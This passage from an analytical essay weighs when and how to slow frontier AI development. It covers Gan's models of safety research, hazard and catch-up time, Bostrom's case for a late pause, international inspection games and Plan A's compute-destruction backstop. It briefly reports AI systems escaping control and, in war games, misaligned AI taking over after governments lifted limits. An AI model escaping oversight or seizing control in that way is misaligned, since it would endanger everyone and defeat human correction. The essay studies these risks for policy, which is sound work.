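Greenblatt proposes handing the work over before the step to AI systems no smarter than top human experts, which would then work out how to align anything smarter. But these systems would also lack evidence from beyond human level, and under Plan C they would have only the time left in the company's lead. Plan A would give them and the human researchers working with them years before AI went beyond that level, though Irving's phase shift would still lie ahead.

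Irving does see a use for even a pause of a few months, which might let a company choose a safer training method that was 2 to 10 times slower than its usual one. If a training run normally took two months, a method half as fast would take four, which would fit within a six-month lead. A method ten times slower would take 20 months on the same chips, and no version of Plan C lasts that long.

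## Whether a month is worth more early or late

A company or government that can delay for only a few months has to decide when to use them. Some people who argue about this use "early" to mean 2026, while others mean the start of takeoff, when AI can already do all of a company's coding but is still far from superintelligence.

### The case for slowing late

Supporters of a late slowdown expect researchers to get more done in each month of it. AI Futures Project argues that time is much more valuable late in takeoff because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Larsen and colleagues made much the same argument in 2022.

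A late month should also teach researchers more, because they could study a system very similar to the dangerous one instead of a much earlier one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that nobody knows the exact design of the system that matters until it exists, which limits what anyone can test before then.

Finally, the danger per month is highest near the end. If most of the risk falls in the last few months before superintelligence, those seem the obvious months to lengthen.

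Some people add that delay is scarce, since a country with a one-year lead can use that year only once. In *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, describes a political version of this worry, that an early pause would use up a stock of "pausing credit". People also fear a backlash if governments pause AI and nothing bad happens. Grace disputes both of these and the other usual reasons for waiting.

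### The case for slowing early

Grace doubts that anyone can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time and the companies would keep moving into danger while governments organised. She also thinks that by the time people are confident the current models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin.

One of her readers sketched a timeline for how it might happen. Campaigners would first have to win over policymakers and the public, and experts would have to work out how to track chips. Governments would then negotiate, probably fail, negotiate again, and agree to a pause that starts two years later. Another reader thought the US government could quickly achieve most of a pause by telling the big companies to stop and settling the details afterwards. That reader cited the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, which did show that the government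 can act fast. But as others replied, stopping the release of a model doesn't stop the company from developing the next one.

Grace expects a first pause to make a second one easier, because governments would already have systems for it and people would have seen that pausing works. One of her readers was less sure, noting that COVID-19 restrictions may have left the public less willing to accept such measures again. Another gave about 50-50 odds that an early pause would help a later one, since a pause that let China catch up while present risks were low could discredit the idea of pausing.

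Some members of AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing in 2026 would clearly be good on balance, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. All are confident that it should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They also want to pilot a moderate version now. They warn that a plan to wait for that milestone might never be carried out, because the government could change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones.

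That possibility reduces the value of a late month. If a late month is worth five early ones but there is only a one-in-ten chance of getting it, it is worth half an early month on average. The early month's value also depends on the chance of getting it.

Extra time early on also suits work that takes years, such as developing new theories or training senior researchers. Slowing down early may not shrink a country's lead much. If American companies' security is poor but improving, racing now lets China steal very capable models, whereas slower progress gives the companies time to secure the more capable ones.

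The remaining argument for slowing early is that a late pause means waiting while a dangerous AI system already exists. In November 2026, an economist at Texas A&M University tried to estimate how much that matters.

### Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) is about the period from when AI can fully automate coding until it outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, a company devotes 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, which here covers alignment, interpretability and testing. Its total compute doubles every six months.

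Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects people from the current model and every later one. Gan measures this stock in units that each halve the remaining monthly danger. More compute builds knowledge faster, but with diminishing returns. A twentyfold increase in safety's share of a company's compute, from 5% to 100%, would build knowledge only about 2.7 times as fast.

The danger comes from two sources, a distinction Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Having a model of a given strength is dangerous for as long as it exists, because each month gives it another chance to escape control. Building a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how the new one will behave, and this depends on the size of the step, not on how long the company takes over it. Gan's formula for the monthly danger, or hazard, is:

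monthly hazard = (hazard of having the model + hazard per step × pace of development) ÷ 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of halvings that safety knowledge has achieved so far.

In this model, delay by itself increases the total risk. Suppose an AI system carries a 1% risk each month and building its successor carries a 10% risk. If the company takes five months to build the successor, the total is roughly 15%. If it takes ten, the total is roughly 20%, because building the successor is just as risky and the first system adds five more months of risk. The extra months help only if what researchers learn in that time reduces the risk by more than the delay adds.

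### How much research a risk limit requires

Gan then imagines a regulator who promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. The ceiling in the example is close to 5% a month for three frontier companies together, or 1.6% each.

Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the regulator needs the danger halved about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and the company gives it all its compute, each halving takes 2.9 months and all 5.8 take about 17 months.

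The time available is 30 months, made up of 18 for takeoff at full speed and the 12 that the deadline allows. Producing the safety knowledge takes about 17.2 months, which fits easily. But if safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. The work fits only if productivity is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level. Below that, nobody can produce the knowledge in time, even by changing the order of the work or the date of the pause.

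| Productivity of safety research (Gan's assumption = 1) | Minimum months of all-out safety research | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 | Yes, barely |
| 0.6 | 29 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 | No |

The answer is unknown between 0.57 and 0.69 because the minimum doesn't account for building the final model, which a company would never do if it spent all its compute on safety for 30 months. Gan therefore looks for a policy that also leaves compute for development.

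### Learning first

Gan's proposed policy takes advantage of growing compute. For the first year, the company stops improving its models and spends everything on safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, exactly one year late.

Suppose it began with 100,000 chips and would have used 50,000 of them for capability research. A year later it has the equivalent of 400,000. It still needs only 50,000 to develop at the original pace, an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can keep using the other 350,000 for safety research. Because the total keeps doubling at the same rate, an eighth remains enough to the end.

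This policy works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe over the whole of takeoff is 2% under the policy, compared with 75% for a company that goes at full speed. At 0.69 times that productivity, the risk under the policy is 8%, and the risk at full speed would be higher than 75%.

The policy needs 0.69 rather than 0.57 mostly because building the final model is dangerous. At the original pace, building it is as dangerous as having it, so the company needs one more halving.

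Under this plan, customers get no service until takeoff ends in month 30. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years and 13% of what they would have received over five. Gan also calculates a version that takes less service from customers, for a regulator who is confident that research is as productive as assumed. The company learns for seven and a half months and then gives customers about 39% of its compute. Customers lose 4.1% of five years' service, and the risk is 8%.

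A company probably couldn't carry out the expensive version, because the policy depends on compute doubling every six months, and a company without paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy the chips. Gan assumes compute will grow this fast whatever the rules are, and lists this among the model's limitations. A government could pay for the chips. A regulator could instead choose the cheaper version, but that version needs stronger evidence about research.

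The policy also depends on early findings remaining useful. If half of the knowledge became irrelevant as AI advanced from the start to the end of takeoff, the expensive version would need research to be 7% more productive than Gan assumes. Geoffrey Irving's doubts about the step beyond human level apply here too.

### What the numbers rest on

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The studies of AI agents correcting misbehaving models, for example, measured test scores, which can't tell us how many months of such work would halve the chance of losing control of a much stronger system.

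Gan took the main inputs from AI Futures Project's example of a risk cap and calls them judgements, not estimates. They include the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk at full speed, the reduction to 40% under regulation, and the year a rival would need to catch up. AI Futures Project offered the risk figures "for the sake of example".

The productivity figure is even less secure, because Gan had to infer it. He treated the regulation that cuts the risk to 40% as if it were a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. He then calculated that, for the pause to have that effect, each month would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of this number, which comes from a guess about a policy and an assumption about how the policy works.

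Some of the other inputs affect the two thresholds less. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are only 5 to 10%. When he starts from a lower risk and lowers the ceiling in proportion, the thresholds don't change. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, they fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59.

So a regulator can't conclude from the model that learning first would bring the risk down to 8%. The model better supports the conclusion that a promise to limit both danger and delay is only as reliable as the evidence about safety research. Research that reliably measured the benefit of safety work could be very valuable, because it would show whether such a promise was possible.

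### When a later pause is better

Gan can also compare pauses that begin at different times. If a company pauses and then resumes the path it was on, the value of a short extra delay is:

value of a month = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of takeoff, the remaining hazard totals 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of research at its usual share of compute adds 0.086 of knowledge, so the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002 of hazard because the first model is not very dangerous. The net benefit is 0.117, so a one-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%.

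The value then falls, and from about month 16 onwards a pause of this kind does more harm than good, even though three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. By the time a company reaches those months, its model is already dangerous to keep, and there is less danger left for new knowledge to prevent. The concentration of risk near the end is therefore a reason to look for the knowledge earlier, so that the company has it by then.

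That calculation assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that its findings never become outdated. Gan drops both assumptions and finds that a later pause is better if the extra protection it gives afterwards is greater than the protection lost by waiting plus any increase in danger during the pause itself. The extra protection can come from stronger models making research more productive, or from findings having less time to become outdated.

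In the example, the company pauses for 12 months and moves its capability compute to safety research.

| Research productivity by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful throughout takeoff | Best month to start | Risk after starting at once | Risk after starting at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
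| Tripled | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and old findings lose value, and even then the gain is about three percentage points. With a 36-month takeoff, the gain would be six points, and the best time to start would be month 26.

The gain is small partly because capability rises slowly at first in Gan's takeoff. By month nine it has covered less than a fifth of the distance, and research is only about a fifth more productive than at the start. People who favour slowing late often expect much more help from AI than this. If research became ten times as productive within a few months, waiting would look better than it does in the table, provided the models were still safe enough to work with.

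A ceiling on monthly risk can make the best date for a pause earlier or later. In the case in the last row of the table, no 12-month pause keeps risk under the original ceiling. If the regulator raises the ceiling to about three times its original level, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Findings from an earlier pause would protect the final models too little, and by month 16 the company would already have exceeded the ceiling.

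The results favour slowing at the start of takeoff over slowing near its end. None of this settles whether to pause in 2026, because Gan's month zero had not arrived by then. Whether to slow before takeoff begins depends on how well research on present models applies to later models, and on the political questions that Grace and her readers disagree about.

### Whether constant limits slow the wrong stage

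AI Futures Project objects to rules that fix the share of compute a company may use for capability research. Such rules gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, which it calls "the opposite of what we want". It has the same objection to requiring companies to use older models for AI research. It prefers a cap on risk, which allows fast progress while the danger is low and slows it later. It grants that extra time with weaker models can be useful when companies can't stop rivals from stealing or copying the strong ones.

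Gan compared the two approaches using the project's risk figures. He adjusted each rule so that it delayed AI by at most a year, then calculated how much it would reduce the 75% risk under different assumptions about safety research.

| Assumption about safety research | Reduction from fixed shares of compute (percentage points) | Reduction from a risk ceiling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 59 | 11 |
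| Half as productive | 35 | −21 (risk rises) |
| Half of the knowledge becomes outdated | 47 | −2 (risk rises) |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 63 | 65 |
| Productivity rises with total compute | 71 | 74 |

In the main case, the fixed shares do far better than the ceiling. They raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25% on the first day, and each discovery protects people from the time it is made. The ceiling changes nothing until the danger reaches the limit, around month 13. By the time the company has to slow down, it already has a dangerous model. If research is weak, the company spends so many extra months with that model that the total danger can exceed what it would have been at full speed.

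The ceiling is slightly better when research improves a lot during takeoff, as AI Futures Project expects. So the project could be right about its preferred rule, but its reason is incomplete, because slowing at a low level of capability is a mistake only if research done at that level is much less useful than research done later.

The comparison is also biased against the ceiling. In Gan's version, a company moves compute to safety only when it has to slow down, but a sensible company would start earlier if it expected to reach the ceiling. AI Futures Project also wants its risk cap to reward companies for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, and Gan's simple rule includes neither incentive.

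If safety research achieved nothing, the fixed shares would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, since companies would spend longer with every model. Even then, a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by nearly 5 points, because the company's compute would keep growing during the pause and it would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. That result holds only if rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress, and many people fear that it is more dangerous. Bostrom, for instance, lists a burst of progress after a pause as one of the ways a pause could backfire.

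### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom compares the danger of AI with the danger of living without it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Waiting lets researchers make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk that everyone dies, and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. By his simplest formula, the best time to launch is then a little over seven years away, when the risk has fallen to about 10%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only 2 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes. Damon Binder had weighed similar risks in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational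 gamble for humanity.

In Bostrom's later models, the speed of safety research varies over time. He expects moderate progress before AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he leaves loosely defined). Once researchers have AGI, he expects a "safety windfall", because they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress is then very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year. Over the next several years it drops back to roughly its earlier pace, and after that it is very slow.

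In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for some months or a few years after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it fully. In some, it is even worth reaching AGI sooner so that this productive period starts sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

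Bostrom's and Gan's results seem opposed because they describe different situations. In Bostrom's basic model, the AI poses no danger until it is launched, and the main harm from waiting is that people die of other causes during the pause. In Gan's model, people have already come through much of the danger by late takeoff, and the newest AI can cause a catastrophe while researchers study it. Bostrom also assumes that research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, whereas in Gan's main case it is equally productive throughout.

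If a company can safely contain a finished system, Bostrom's late pause looks much better, though the Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt that companies can. But containment alone would not reverse Gan's result, because even if pausing carried no risk, an early month would protect people from more of the danger ahead. To reverse it, late research would also have to be more productive, or early findings would have to become outdated.

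Bostrom's models have drawn criticism for their ethics too. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now in the paper. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait to avoid extinction, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that point of view. In a note on the paper's forum version, he says that he set this wider question aside and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

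Counting future generations would weaken his case for hurrying towards AGI more than his case for pausing once it exists. Hurrying makes sense mainly because people are dying now, whereas pausing later makes sense if researchers learn fastest from the finished system, no matter how many people's interests are counted.

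## How long bought time lasts

The best time to start a slowdown depends partly on how long it will last. A slowdown can end if rivals outside it catch up or a country withdraws. It can also end if chips built in the meantime make cheating quicker, or if someone finds algorithms so efficient that dangerous work no longer needs a large data centre.

### If the United States slows down alone

Rivals would probably end this kind of slowdown. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much Chinese progress comes from American work, and China would soon have nothing new to copy or steal. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that American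 researchers discovered. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he also assumes Chinese spies have deeply penetrated all the American companies, though little about this is public.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds these estimates into a model with a leader and a follower. In its simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Suppose the gap is 60 points and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. At that speed, it is six months behind the leader. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so copying adds less each month. When 30 points remain, it adds only 4.

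months to catch up = ln(1 + copying ÷ own research) ÷ share of the gap that copying closes each month

Here that is ln(1 + 8 ÷ 2) ÷ (8 ÷ 60), or about 12 months, twice the original lead.

The model can't confirm AI Futures Project's figures, because Gan chose the mix of copying and research to fit them. The mix is also very uncertain. If catching up takes a year, a lead of four months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from copying, while a lead of eight months implies 58%.

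A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. In the model, it needs to spend only about 0.9% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead indefinitely. But its lead would eventually shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to react if the follower sped up, and by then the follower would have spent years building dangerous AI of its own.

Counting the danger from both countries, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if they race. A 12-month pause by the leader, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers it to 29%. Giving 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety, as AI Futures Project suggested, lowers it to 41%. A simple cap on monthly risk raises it to 97%, because the leader slows down late in takeoff and the follower catches up while both have very dangerous models.

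These results assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by stopping its project. If the follower carries on, the risk is 94% with the leader's pause and 99% without it. A year that the leader gains by pausing alone may therefore reduce the risk very little unless the leader's alignment research also makes the follower's AI safer, or the leader can prevent the follower from finishing.

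Better security would add a little time. If the leader halved the rate of copying, the follower would need 14.9 months instead of 12. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its chips, would add a month and a half. AI Futures Project also hopes that China might slow down voluntarily, and says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, which would protect the lead by ending the slowdown.

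### Whether research would move abroad

Another objection to a national slowdown is that it would send research to other countries. Researchers could take jobs where no limits apply, and investors could fund companies there. In the example above, if emigrants doubled the follower's own research from 2 points a month to 4, it would catch up in about eight months. The leader would lose a third of its time, but the follower would still depend heavily on copying.

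Nobody knows how many people would leave. Ideas and staff move easily, but the chips for a large training run are easier to control. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries they strongly influence. The American government could keep emigrants in a third country from getting Nvidia's chips, but not Huawei's.

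Kokotajlo thinks the opposite effect is more important. He says China learns so much from American companies that slowing them down may be the most effective way to slow China. That seems right for the first months of a slowdown, when China has the most to copy. It becomes less true as the gap closes and China has to rely on its own research.

Displacement would also threaten a deal that covered only the United States and China. Over a year or two, Plan A would bring in the other countries that have major AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain.

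### The clock in an agreement

AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could buy years and potentially decades. Gan's main finding is that such an agreement becomes easier to break as it gets older if countries keep adding chips. If both countries stop capability research and the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, a secret project that starts later has more chips to work with.

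| Months of compliance before the follower cheats | Months it then needs to reach the leader's frozen level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspections that are fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to find a project, the leader still has two months to restart if the project began on the first day, but the follower has already overtaken the leader if it began a year later.

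To estimate when a deal would stop being worthwhile, Gan gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Cheating without a response from the other side is worth 3.2, a mutual pause 2.5, a race 1.0, and waiting while the other country cheats 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both race.

A country gains nothing by cheating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly the 2.5 it would get from a mutual pause. Even then, a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and faster inspections cost more. Each country will accept a cost of at most 1.5, the difference in payoff between a mutual pause and a race. In the main example, the cost passes that limit when the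 follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, just before the end of month 19.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would pay for the deal |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
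| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research and so doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a deal between such near-equals possible.

Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This makes the pause safer, so each country has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections. It doesn't lengthen the time a cheat needs, which still falls below six months after two years. In Gan's simulation, matched research lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. He applies the same proportional cut to the risk of a mutual pause in the game, which extends the deal by six and a half months. Alignment research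 might therefore help to prolong the pause that gives it time.

These dates depend on assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and the payoffs depend on those values. The game also assumes that a pause carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a race 40%. When he uses the risks from his own simulation, about 2% and 80%, the deal works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart isn't believable, so inspections don't deter cheating.

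The shrinking catch-up time is more dependable than the dates because it follows from growing compute, whatever the payoffs are. It is a serious problem for Plan A, whose main pause lasts about five years. Gan suggests tightening inspection standards over time or restarting earlier.

### How agreements break down

A country could also leave for reasons unrelated to this calculation. Kokotajlo mentions a war over Taiwan that ends the inspections, and a new American president who believes that companies can now build superintelligence safely. A country at war might not give the year's notice that MIRI's draft treaty requires.

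Some deals may fail before they start. If smuggling has left China's government unsure where the country's chips are, it can't prove to the United States that China has no secret project, even if there is none.

Larsen's worry about agreements collapsing came from war games, which Kokotajlo described in more detail to 80,000 Hours. Their group has run about 100 games, most starting a few months before AI automates AI research. The players representing the United States and China quite often agree to shut everything down, but usually too late, after an AI system has escaped.

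About ten games began with both countries already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, governments limited compute without making the research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do automated alignment research, so alignment research had made little progress after a couple of years. A new administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over.

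War games are better at revealing how an agreement could fail than at estimating how long a real one would last. The players are guessing what governments would do, and most of the games cover only about a year.

### Destroying the compute built after a deal

If a deal collapses after several years, development could resume much faster than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. A country that broke the deal could also use any algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned.

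Under Plan A, if the deal fails, the countries would destroy the compute built after it was made, which would return them to roughly where they started. The new chips would need codes sent regularly by the rival country to keep working. The countries would also build their new data centres within each other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks seizing or destroying a data centre there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one near Washington.

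Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then a very fast takeoff could be over. The cheating country might also have disabled the shutdown codes or sent troops to defend its data centres.

The greatest doubt it raises is whether the other country would go through with the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it would protect the country that broke the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. China would also fall further behind, because the United States would then have about ten times as much compute as China instead of about twice. The two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild.

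Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff, and that a country would still act if it expected a rival's AI to disempower it. If other countries weren't frightened enough to act, he thinks the danger would probably be lower than it is today, though he admits a mistaken safety case could have reassured them. Forethought's argument is stronger, since a government would have only days to decide whether to wreck its own economy over a danger its experts might dispute.

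Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, where countries stop building chips and factories but let software improve slowly. If that proved wrong, they could build more chips later, but it would be hard to persuade anyone to destroy trillions of dollars' worth. A freeze on chips would also remove the cause of Gan's clock, because anyone cheating would have no more compute in the second year than in the first.

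Kokotajlo calls a freeze on chips a very reasonable alternative but still prefers Plan A. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he suspects that new designs are more likely to break alignment methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips would also let developers use a safe method that needed ten times as much compute. So although a freeze would probably make an agreement last longer, alignment researchers might get less done in that time.

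### If algorithms make large data centres unnecessary

Limits on chips become less effective if AI needs fewer of them. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments can find. In one of its scenarios, China hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo thinks a hidden project using the remaining 1% couldn't overtake projects run in the open within a couple of years, but could become dangerous over decades.

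The secret project would take about four years to make up for having a hundredth of the compute if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the past rate given in MIRI's draft treaty, and it could use every improvement. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. If a small project gained only a tenth as much from each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, catching up would take about 40 years, which makes the range of estimates too wide to plan around.

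Kokotajlo points out that people who fear small secret projects should worry even more about the present. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with a hidden cluster, OpenAI or Anthropic could probably do it in months with their data centres. His argument supports acting soon, but it doesn't show that inspecting large data centres would be enough.

The reader who wanted to treat AI research like nuclear secrets thinks long-lasting controls are feasible, because the United States has restricted publication about military radar since the Second World War. This reader considers slower discovery the main benefit of secrecy, and cites Google's publication of the transformer as an example of what sharing can do. The transformer is the design behind modern language models, and its publication gave OpenAI and Anthropic the basis for their products.

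One objection was that secrecy would weaken public scrutiny. The reader answered that scrutiny matters mainly if companies keep building new models, and the reader wants to ban that. The reader also puts most hope in theorists such as those at MIRI, who need hardly any compute, while Plan A relies on large experiments and AI assistants. Secrecy would do less damage to a small group of theorists than to a field that needs thousands of people to check one another's experiments.

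The reader conceded that keeping American research from foreign governments could push them to invest more in their own. Restrictions on publication would therefore work best inside an agreement, with each country's researchers present in the other's laboratories. The case for restrictions is also stronger the longer the slowdown lasts. In a one-year pause, a new algorithm probably wouldn't make small projects competitive, and publishing would help alignment researchers use the year. Over several decades, somebody may well find an algorithm that does make them competitive. Forethought suggests a more selective approach in which developers favour algorithms that work only at large scale, so that leaks are of little use to a secret project.

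### What researchers could finish

A research programme has to fit into the time a slowdown is likely to last, because development afterwards may be too fast for further research. The table uses the invented programmes from the discussion of windows: five months for AI agents to repair known failures, two years for expert-level AI to work on questions that are hard to check, and 12 years for people to develop a new theory. It also includes the roughly 40 years before genetically enhanced children could become researchers.

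| Slowdown | Time it might last | Repair | Expert-level AI | New theory | Enhanced researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1 year | Finished | Half done at best | No | No |
| US–China pause, Gan's main example | 19 months | Finished | Four-fifths done at best | No | No |
| The same, with matched safety research | 25 months | Finished | Finished, if such AI exists at the start | No | No |
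| Plan A, if it holds | 10 years | Finished | Finished | Two years short | No |
| Long halt, if it holds | 40 years | Finished | Never starts, if the halt comes before such AI exists | Finished | Just beginning work |

The United States alone could therefore give researchers time for repair and for some of the security work and staff training that would make a later slowdown more useful. Giving expert-level AI time to do the research would require a deal with China that lasts about two years and begins late enough for that AI to exist. In Gan's example, the AI finishes that work with matched safety research and nearly finishes it without.

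Plans that depend on a new theory or a generation of enhanced researchers need an agreement that lasts through several American presidencies and probably some large improvements in algorithms. Freezing the supply of chips would make that more plausible, but nobody has good evidence that an agreement on AI could last that long.
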